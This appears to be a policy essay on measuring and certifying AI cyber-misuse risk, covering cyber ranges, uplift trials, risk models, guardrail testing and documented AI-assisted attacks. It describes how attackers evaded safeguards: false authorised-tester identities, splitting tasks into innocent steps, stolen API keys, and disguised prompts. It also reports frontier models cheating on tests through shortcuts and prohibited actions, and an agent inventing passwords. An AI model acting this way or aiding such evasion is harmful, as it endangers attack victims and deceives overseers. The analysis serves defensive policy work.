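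A real attack requires many steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps over all ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent.

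Zero Energy, the hardest range so far from the AI Security Institute (AISI), has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which is good evidence that it would succeed at least three times in four under the same conditions.

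Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models are capable of, but the public may not be able to get them to do it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

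The same test gives some evidence of how many attacks each attacker would attempt. Thesis9 reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. At that price, cost would hardly stop an attacker from trying 20 times instead of 10. Fear of the police or a shortage of targets worth attacking might, but a simulated network includes neither. It also has no victims, so the damage per successful attack has to be estimated from other evidence.

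Cheating is another difficulty. AISI looked for it in five leading models during cyber tests, and all five tried to get around the rules with shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A criminal wouldn't mind a model breaking rules, so some of this cheating may reflect skill that would help in an attack. But a shortcut that exists only because of how the test was built won't exist in a hospital's network, so a score that includes it overstates the danger.

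Most of these results concern a model rather than a product. The bank's agent cannot run code, so it could not carry out a long attack even if its underlying model could. To find the chance of success with a product, a tester would have to repeat the exercise with the product developer's tools, instructions and guardrails in place.

### Studies of people with and without AI

A controlled study compares people who have AI with similar people who do not. Like a benchmark, it measures the chance of success, but its results reflect people's mistakes and decisions to give up. It can also show whether AI makes people faster, which affects how many attempts each attacker could make.

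Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three groups: people alone, with access to the usual tools such as web search; AI alone; and people with AI. They divide the performance of people with AI by that of people alone to get an uplift ratio. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the AI has given people a new ability.

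AISI commissioned the largest recent randomised trial from the research organisation RAND to study less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges formed three chains, each representing a complete attack.

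The groups' rates of completing a whole chain generally did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for more technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

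This result does not prove that AI gave no help, because a trial of 157 people, split between skill levels and challenges, can easily miss a moderate effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that, where the danger is serious, missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Anyone who reports that a model is safe should also have to show that its effect falls within limits set beforehand.

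Newer models soon made the trial's results out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that drew on no real cyber expertise, and intervened only when a process got stuck. In the trial, people with chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

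*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used agents from the start. The researchers recruited 40 people for a penetration test, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission so that the owner can fix its weaknesses. They matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use AI. Everyone had eight hours on an identical practice network. Those with AI used Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised work.

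Participants with AI found an average of 15.3 security problems and scored 65.95 points, while those without it found 5.6 and scored 26.75. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Among participants with AI, 65 per cent got into the internal part of the network, compared with 15 per cent of those without it. But the highest individual score, 158, came from a participant without AI.

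The size of the uplift depends on which outcome is measured. By Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio, it is about 2.5 for the score and 4.3 for reaching the internal network. The researchers also ran the same agent alone, once. It scored 76, above the average for people with AI, but did not reach the internal network. Judging by that one run, a test of AI alone would have overstated the scores of people with AI and understated how often they reached the internal network.

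Participants with AI took 505 actions against systems they had no permission to test, compared with 8 by those without it. Four people took most of the 505.

Studies disagree about whether AI helps beginners or experts more. RAND's trial hinted at larger gains for novices. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a good deal and less skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box did not assign AI at random, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

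None of these studies measures marginal uplift, because none compares one product with its closest rival. In the invented example, attackers succeed 3 per cent of the time with the product and 2.9 per cent with the rival. A trial would need about 450,000 attempts with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. Testers could use easier tasks, but they would then have to assume that the difference also applies to real attacks.

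### Expert estimates of all four factors

A quantitative risk model covers the whole formula, using expert estimates for the numbers that nobody can measure. The most detailed public example comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach, which its developers hope to extend to all four systemic risks in the EU code of practice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur fraud to espionage by states.

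They first estimate the harm attackers would cause without significant help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, they estimate that 10 moderately skilled groups would each launch 200 attacks a year, that 6.4 per cent would succeed, and that each success would do about $0.8 million in damage. The total is $102 million a year. As a check, they worked out that each group member would take in about $210,000 in ransom before costs, which seemed plausible.

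The next step is to estimate how each factor changes as AI improves. The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each expert looked at benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for instance, how many groups would attack if an AI could solve a given task. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons with each other, then estimated again. A computer drew thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

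This took so much work that the human experts covered only the small-business scenario. For the other eight, the researchers asked an AI model to play five experts with different backgrounds. The estimates implied that the best AI of late 2025 had already increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase in all seven.

SaferAI's method of dividing up an increase uses the logarithm of each factor's growth, so that the shares add up to the whole. In the invented example, attempts per attacker would account for 46 per cent of the rise, and the number of attackers and the success rate for 27 per cent each. A benchmark that measured the success rate perfectly would therefore explain about a quarter of the rise.

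The estimates are very uncertain. With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for the small-business scenario ranged from about $9 million a year at the fifth percentile to $1.75 billion at the ninety-fifth. Human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. They also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far apart estimates of it can be.

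Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The model also leaves out how defenders might respond, for example by using AI to repair their systems. It would be hard to base a pass mark for a certificate on estimates like these. The estimates are more useful for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

 

They are more useful for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

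### Where AI companies set their cyber thresholds

The cyber thresholds in model developers' safety frameworks correspond to different parts of the formula, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can do far more against well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. These definitions describe what a model can do, mainly its chance of success and how many attempts it makes possible, so a tester can compare them fairly directly with results from a cyber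 range. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy look much like the High level, though they faced no security team, so it is debatable whether the target was "reasonably well-defended".

In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the cyber uplift threshold if it could significantly assist high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. In the September version, which dropped the cost test, a model reached the threshold if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

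The newer wording is closer to what matters, because a tenfold cut in cost increases harm only if cost was what held attackers back. A model might also cause severe harm without making attacks cheaper, by helping them succeed more often or do more damage. But cost is much easier to test. Someone can compare a $50 run with the wages of a human team, whereas expected harm requires estimates of all four factors. The threshold also has no figure for what counts as severe. Google's change therefore makes its decisions depend more on the kind of judgement that SaferAI's experts found difficult.

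The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations, meaning the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, as a capability to investigate. Anthropic tested for this ability, but the policy set no formal threshold at which a result would automatically trigger a higher level of protection.

Vaccaro and colleagues complain that companies carry out their commitments on uplift with different tasks, criteria and ways of reporting, so nobody can compare the results. This affects certificates too. An auditor who accepts a model developer's report as evidence for AIUC-1 may read in it that the model is below the company's cyber threshold, but the auditor can't interpret that result without knowing which threshold the company used.

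McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* as a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, but they say it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. They suggest that a report should explain which threat a test is relevant to, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many times the testers ran it, and how people perform on the same tasks. It should also state which safeguards were active, because a low score with safeguards on might mean that the model lacks the skill or only that it refused to use it.

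### Testing a product's guardrails

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get a product to do something it should refuse. For cyber misuse, they measure the share of harmful requests that get past the guardrails. This share affects how much of the product's help reaches attackers, though it is not one of the four factors.

Murray and colleagues left guardrails out of their calculations and assumed that attackers could use everything the AI could do. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since the attackers in the invented example caused $10 million of harm before they had any AI.

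Suppose the product's guardrails turn away nine in ten attackers, who all go to the rival. The guardrails then prevent roughly nine-tenths of the product's marginal uplift, or about $4 million. If the rival also had good guardrails and attackers had nowhere else to go, the same guardrails on the product would prevent much more. A guardrail's effect therefore depends partly on other companies, and a test of one product cannot show this. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the best models anyone can download trailed the leading ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, so the next best tool may not be far behind.

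RAND's trial gives some idea of how guardrails affect ordinary users. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The refusals slowed people down, which leaves a person fewer attempts in a day, but did not necessarily stop anyone.

A low failure rate for single requests can also be misleading. If 5 per cent of harmful requests get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals and developers can block accounts that keep asking. A tester should therefore report how often a persistent user succeeds within a fixed time or budget, as well as the share of single harmful requests that get through.

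Red-teamers often stop testing once a product generates something harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether anyone could use the output, and that testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools. A guardrail may fail and reveal only what is in any textbook, or it may hold 99 times in 100 and fail on the one request that would have made an attack possible.

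### Can guardrail tests make up for not knowing the number of attackers?

The most serious objection to this testing is that nobody can count future attackers by examining a product. Whether AI brings in 500 more of them, as in the invented example, depends on people's skills, motives, fear of arrest and knowledge of what the tools can do. The NCSC judges it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools will give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into systems, but no test of a coding agent could confirm this, because it is an intelligence assessment about the whole market.

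Controlled studies offer a little indirect evidence. In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and the researchers suggest that it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. People who would once have given up might therefore become attackers. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve challenges that defeated technically skilled people in 2025. These findings show that more people could attack but not how many would, and the participants were volunteers who faced no risk of prison.

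Defenders of product-level tests can reply that a developer doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. If a new guardrail halves the share of attackers who get useful help from a product, it roughly halves the product's contribution to harm, whether there are 1,000 attackers or 100,000. The developer can change its guardrails but not the number of attackers, so it makes sense to test the guardrails.

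This reply is convincing for comparing two versions of the same product. The comparison holds the attackers constant, so their number cancels out.

The guardrail result works less well for comparing different products. The bank's agent might let through 10 per cent of harmful requests and a powerful coding agent only 2 per cent. But the coding agent could contribute far more to attacks, because it can do more for the few people who get past its guardrails. A tester would need to combine the guardrail result with a measure of capability, such as the product's performance on a cyber range with its guardrails off. Even then, the results would rank products by danger without giving a figure in dollars.

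The number of attackers matters again in deciding whether a requirement is worth its cost. Preventing nine-tenths of a marginal uplift of $4.4 million could justify an expensive test every three months. With a hundredth as many attackers, the benefit would be about $40,000, and the test might cost more than the harm it prevented.

Guardrails can also stop people who are trying to prevent attacks. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 159 had used AI tools for it in the previous year, most often general coding agents. Their requests can look much like a criminal's. A product that refused all such requests would get a perfect score in a test that counted only harmful ones, but it could leave weaknesses for attackers to find and so make attacks more likely to succeed. A fair test would include legitimate security work and count how often the product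 refuses it.

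## Should product developers be tested for cyber misuse, or only model developers?

Most of the benefit comes from testing model developers, because a small number of them supply the models in many products. A product needs its own test if its developer has added tools that make the model more useful to attackers, or if it lacks the model's original guardrails. The attacks that AI companies documented in 2025 and 2026 fit this division of testing fairly well. But several of the attackers stole their access to a model from another company, and a test for cyber misuse would not have stopped them.

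### Documented attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, for espionage, and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

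Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms running authorised tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

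Chatbot cases from the same autumn were more modest. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users, apparently Russian-speaking criminals, who asked ChatGPT for help developing malware. OpenAI also banned accounts that used the chatbot for phishing and scripts in a campaign against targets that included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The Washington Times (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its models had not given attackers "novel offensive capabilities".

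The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, resemble the espionage campaign more than the chatbot cases. Many of the attackers reached Claude through its programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. Customers identify themselves with a secret string of characters called a key, and anyone who steals a key can send requests at the customer's expense.

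One widely reported attack used downloadable models, which anyone can copy, run and modify. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that eight AI agents spent four days in July attacking Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli security firm Dream discovered the attack, and Taiwan's digital ministry later confirmed it, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Dream thinks the operator worked in Chinese, but SecurityBrief Asia notes that nobody has linked the attack to a state or a known group.

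The table lists the campaigns in which investigators counted targets. All but the last come from Anthropic.

| Attackers | Product they used | Targets | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Coding agent | About 30, a handful breached | 80–90% of tactical work |
| Russian espionage group | Coding agent with custom workflows | More than 20 | Most stages automated |
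| Chinese-speaking group including two students | Claude, running teams of agents | About 50 | Some research continued while the operators were away |
| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Claude, partly through stolen keys | About 200 customers of one software provider, in a single breach | Nearly all of that breach |
| Russian-speaking criminals | Direct access to models, partly through stolen keys | About 30 AI companies in four days | Agents found and exploited weaknesses unsupervised |
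| French-speaking activist | Direct access to Claude through stolen keys | 42, at least 14 breached | Agents helped at every stage, under one person |
| Unidentified operator in Taiwan | Downloadable models | 21 government systems mapped | Minimal human oversight |

Anthropic gives a percentage only for the first campaign, which it estimated from the number and pace of requests. The percentage measures how much of the labour the AI did, and a larger share does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic points out that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

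Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a planned attack in which nobody knows which AI model the criminals used. They intended to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool on a large scale. Google's analysts are highly confident that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. They do not believe it was Gemini, Google's own model. Google may have prevented the attack by warning the tool's maker.

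These are the most striking cases, and ordinary attackers do less with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine per cent had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk, on Anthropic's own scale, rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic also chose accounts it had plenty of detail about, and it can see only the people who use Claude.

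### Would a check have prevented these attacks?

Four-fifths of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model inside it, so for the most common tool in the data it hardly matters whether the model developer or the product developer must do the testing. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the line between model developers and product developers was blurring, and cited Claude Code as an example. Claude Code is a product with its own tools and permissions, but people think of the company that makes it as a model developer.

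Testing Claude Code might have helped against the espionage group if the testers had copied the group's methods, keeping up a false identity for hours and giving the agent one harmless-looking task after another. Asking the agent outright to break into a bank would have revealed little, since the attackers never asked for that. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long, which suggests that a good test should also measure how quickly a company notices an attack in progress.

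Independent product developers were mainly victims in these cases. Attackers searched mobile apps, public code, websites and chatbots for keys that developers had left exposed. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and that the attackers never broke into its own. The French-speaking activist used such keys to run a campaign for a month. The ShinyHunters affiliates used another stolen key to attack other organisations during the roughly three weeks that it worked.

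If the company behind the bank's customer service agent leaves its API key for the underlying model in the bank's mobile app, a thief who finds the key can use the model directly, without having to trick the agent. The agent's instructions, its topic limits and any filters its developer built would no longer apply, and the thief would have a general-purpose model at the developer's expense. Even a perfect score for the agent on a cyber misuse test would not prevent this.

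Testing for exposed keys could have helped, and it is ordinary security work that the bank wants done anyway. The developer could also compare its bill from the model developer with the agent's logs, since requests made with a stolen key would appear on the bill but not in the logs. For an agent like this one, a requirement to protect keys probably does more to protect strangers than F001, AIUC-1's requirement on cyber misuse.

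Certification would not have affected the attack on Taiwan, because the operator built the system from downloadable models and free agent software and had no reason to ask anyone to certify it.

### What each company controls

A product developer inherits the model's abilities and most of its trained behaviour, including which requests it refuses. It may also inherit guardrails that work outside the model. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now come with automatic blocks on activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Defenders whose legitimate work looks similar can apply to a verification programme. The company that built the bank's agent gets these blocks without doing anything, but it can't inspect or adjust them.

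The product developer decides which tools the model can use and what it may do with them. The product developer also usually knows more about the users than the model developer does. Anthropic may see a stream of requests from one corporate account, while the product developer can see that a single customer has made the same prohibited request twenty times that morning.

These powers differ a good deal between products.

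| | Customer service agent without code tools | Coding agent | Model sold through a programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use to an attacker | Little, unless it can be talked out of its job | Writes, runs and corrects code for hours | Depends on the tools the customer connects |
| Who chooses the tools | Product developer | Product developer, and often the user | Customer |
| Who can check users | Product developer or the bank | Product developer | Model developer, for the paying customer only |
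| Who has the useful logs | Product developer | Product developer, with some at the model developer | Model developer has the requests, customer has the rest |
| Most useful check | Whether it stays on topic, and whether its keys are safe | Attempts on a simulated network, with guardrails on | The model's abilities and guardrails, with typical tools attached |

The model sold through an interface is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Google's analysts examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered. The malware sent Gemini a description of what was on the victim's screen and received instructions on where to tap. Its request gave Gemini a harmless role and presented the job as a geometry problem. A model developer that sees only this request has little reason to refuse it. To detect the misuse, the developer would have to notice the pattern across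 many requests or find out more about the customer.

The product developer can see what a coding agent does between requests. If the agent has spent the night scanning the networks of forty companies, this will be obvious from the log of its actions, even if every request looked innocent. The log is only useful if a person or an automated system is reading it, and a check on product developers could reasonably cover whether this happens.

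### The case for testing only model developers

There are far fewer model developers than product developers. If ten model developers each release four important models a year, and a thousand product developers must pass a test every quarter to be certified, testing the models takes 40 tests a year and testing the products takes 4,000. Most of those 4,000 would retest the same 40 models. These numbers are invented, but the real imbalance is surely just as large.

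The model developers also have the expertise. They employ people who track criminal groups, and they see misuse across all their customers. When Anthropic learns how one group got past its guardrails, it can change them, and every product built on that model benefits. A start-up with three employees would have to discover the same method by itself, and its fix would protect only its own product.

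Model-level guardrails also apply to products that are never submitted for certification. A criminal who avoids a certified coding agent and uses a careless competitor's product instead will still face the model developer's guardrails if that product uses a guarded model. Testing the certified agent does not prevent misuse of the competitor's product.

Some evidence suggests that strong guardrails at this level work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable and most heavily guarded models, although attackers were using its weaker models throughout the period. I would not put much weight on this without a longer track record.

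Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so criminals had less opportunity to misuse it. Also, a company can only count the misuse it detects.

### The case for testing products too

The software around a model can change what the model is able to do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives two reasons for Mozilla's sudden success in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. The models had improved, and Mozilla had become much better at steering them, running many at once, and filtering out false alarms. Testing the model alone would have measured only the first improvement.

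Attackers benefit in the same way. Guru and colleagues gave the 2025 espionage group the highest possible risk score, 100, although it used only 30 recognised attack techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it used software that let Claude carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person. Google also saw attackers experimenting with a plug-in for Claude Code that contained lessons from more than 85,000 past software flaws. The plug-in did not change the model, but could direct it to flaws it might otherwise have missed.

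But a test of the product as sold would also have missed the espionage software and the plug-in, because the attackers added both themselves. Testers could try a coding agent with a few popular add-ons, but they can't try everything a user might connect later.

The stronger reason to test products is that the model developer's guardrails can be lost before a model reaches the user, most likely when the model is downloadable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and that users can often undo a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI,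 according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

If a product developer builds a coding agent on such a model, there may be no other company watching for misuse or banning users. In that case, the product developer has to do this itself. A rule that only model developers need testing would leave these products unchecked.

Product developers have a good commercial reason to switch models. On tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and put the cost of V4-Pro at $0.28. A start-up could switch in an afternoon, cutting its costs by more than 90 per cent but losing most of its guardrails. Its customers might not notice any change, except perhaps a lower price.

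Some product developers never built in much protection. Labenz told Kvist that many AI applications had begun as weekend projects and had "zero protections in place", and Kvist broadly agreed. Both have a stake in selling certificates to such companies, but their description is plausible because hackathon projects are often built this way.

### Scaling the test to the product

Kvist's condition was that testing whether an ordinary coding tool could bring down an industry should not be very expensive. The computing is cheap enough. AISI paid about $85 for each run of Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on its simulated company network, so ten runs with a coding agent and ten with the plain model would cost about $1,700. Paying people to build the network and interpret the results costs more, but a certification body could spread that cost by using the same network for every product.

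Comparing the agent with the plain model would also show whether the product needs more attention. If the agent gets no further into the network than the model does with standard tools, the model developer's test results probably cover it. The product developer has added something those results leave out if the agent gets much further. Twenty runs would reveal only a large difference, which is the kind that would be a concern.

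When a certification body tests a product for cyber misuse, the model developer's safeguards may interrupt the test, and the developer's staff may ban the tester's account because the test looks like an attack. The certification body would need permission from each model developer, probably through something like Anthropic's verification programme.

The amount of testing could depend on what users can get out of a product and on whether the model developer's guardrails still apply.

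- The bank's customer service agent needs very little. AIUC-1 already requires a third party to test whether an agent gives answers outside its job, so the tester could add requests for computer code to that test. An agent that refuses to write any code won't write malware.
- A coding agent on a guarded model needs the model developer's results, the comparison with the plain model, and a test of whether a persistent user can get round the guardrails.
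- A coding agent on a downloadable model needs all of this, plus evidence that its developer watches for misuse and can ban users. So does a product whose developer has permission to use a model with fewer restrictions, for instance to sell security testing.

This approach follows the same principle as GovAI's proposal to reserve the heaviest duties for the most capable models. It would spare most small companies, since most business software doesn't need to break into other systems.

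Guru and colleagues found, however, that people who used Claude only as a chatbot posed about the same risk, on Anthropic's scale, as people who used the programming interface or a coding agent. This may be because someone who gets attack code from a chatbot can run it on his own computer. Sorting products by whether they look like a chatbot or an agent would therefore be a mistake. A general-purpose chatbot that writes code should be tested more like the coding agent, and the bank's agent gets the light test only because it handles only banking.

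Some model developers already scale access in a similar way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. A test shows whether this limit on access holds. A product developer that passes its access on to customers could let unregistered people use this dangerous ability, which is another reason to put such products in the most demanding group.

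### Attackers can use uncertified models

Attackers can download a model and ignore the whole system, as the attack on Taiwan shows, so one could object that none of this matters. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developers' protections fail against anyone who controls a downloadable model. They add that a second-rate model may be good enough. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers saved tailored attacks for valuable targets, but an AI agent can try thousands of targets so cheaply that the attacker profits even if very few attempts succeed.

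On the other hand, attackers go to a lot of trouble to get guarded models, which they would not do if models they could download for free were just as good. Criminals steal keys to Claude and sell them through brokers. One group pretended to sell cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their passwords. The criminals who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all failed. Google also reports that attackers seek anonymous access to the premium versions of models.

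At least some attackers seem to think that the best models are worth the effort. Stolen keys also provide free computing and make the attacker's activity appear to come from the key's owner, but those benefits don't explain the hunt for an unreleased model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best downloadable models six to seven months behind the leading models on cyber in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In the summer, AISI had estimated four to seven months, using an older Z.ai model and its own tests. The lag varies by skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

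If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of six or seven months means the leading models can handle tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as the best downloadable ones can. This difference matters most for attacks on well-defended targets, which take many steps, and less for the mass attacks that worry Zhuo and colleagues.

### What the delay is worth to defenders

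The delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before everyone has a tool without safeguards that can find them. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February 2026, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. GLM-5.2, the first downloadable model that AISI judged about as good as Opus 4.6 at short cyber tasks, appeared in June. By then, most Firefox users would already have had the fixes.

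Mozilla later got early access to the more capable Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A few months at this rate can remove many old flaws, which stay fixed even after downloadable models become as capable.

But a fix protects nobody until it is installed, and publishing it can help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox normally updates itself within days, but a hospital may have to test an update on its scanners and wait for a quiet weekend to install it.

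Suppose a software company needs one month to find and fix a flaw, and the hospital needs another three to install the update. If the downloadable model is delayed by six months, the hospital is safe two months before it arrives. If the delay is four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, the hospital finishes updating just as the model arrives. A hospital that updates its machines once a year gains almost nothing in either case. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for only two weeks while selected security firms tested it. In this example, that delay would end before the fix existed.

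The delay also depends on keeping attackers away from the leading models. If a popular coding agent offers one of these models with weak guardrails, or leaves its keys easy to steal, attackers get the newest abilities on the same day as defenders. The best answer to the objection about uncertified models is that guardrails on certified products can help keep an ability from attackers for about half a year, even though they can't do so permanently.

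It also affects when products should be tested. If testing happens every three months and a developer moves its coding agent to a new model the day after a test, the agent could run untested for nearly three months, about half of a six-month delay. A change of model should therefore trigger a new test, at least for products in the two more demanding groups.

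## Does one company's failure damage the rest of its industry?

One company's failure often damages its competitors, with losses ranging from a fraction of one per cent of a competitor's share price to a quarter of a season's sales. The AI industry may be especially exposed, because people who learn that one AI system has failed tend to expect others to fail too. But a failure can also send customers to competitors. The best studies follow the damage for only days or months, while Kvist's case for checking societal harm depends on damage that lasts for years.

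### How companies come to share a reputation

One company's carelessness can harm the reputation of others in its industry, because outsiders often can't judge each company separately. The bank's security chief can't see how the developers of twenty customer service agents protect their passwords, so when one agent leaks a customer's details, the leak is also some evidence about the other nineteen. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a reputation commons, a reputation that companies share because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.

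The name comes from shared pastures and fisheries. Someone who overfishes keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the loss when the stock collapses. Similarly, a developer that skimps on security keeps all the money it saves, while its competitors bear part of the damage if something goes wrong. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) also draws on the economist Jean Tirole, who argued that newcomers to a group can suffer for what earlier members did, long after those members have gone. By that argument, a start-up founded next year may be trusted less because of a leak at another company this year.

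Outsiders sometimes penalise a whole industry even when they know that its members differ. Barnett and King give the example of the American government, which charged all chemical producers a fee for cleaning up toxic waste because it could not work out which of them had filled the dumps. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, some insurers became reluctant to cover any business involving chemicals, including harmless ones. An AI developer could lose its insurance in the same way, even if it had a spotless record and its customers knew that.

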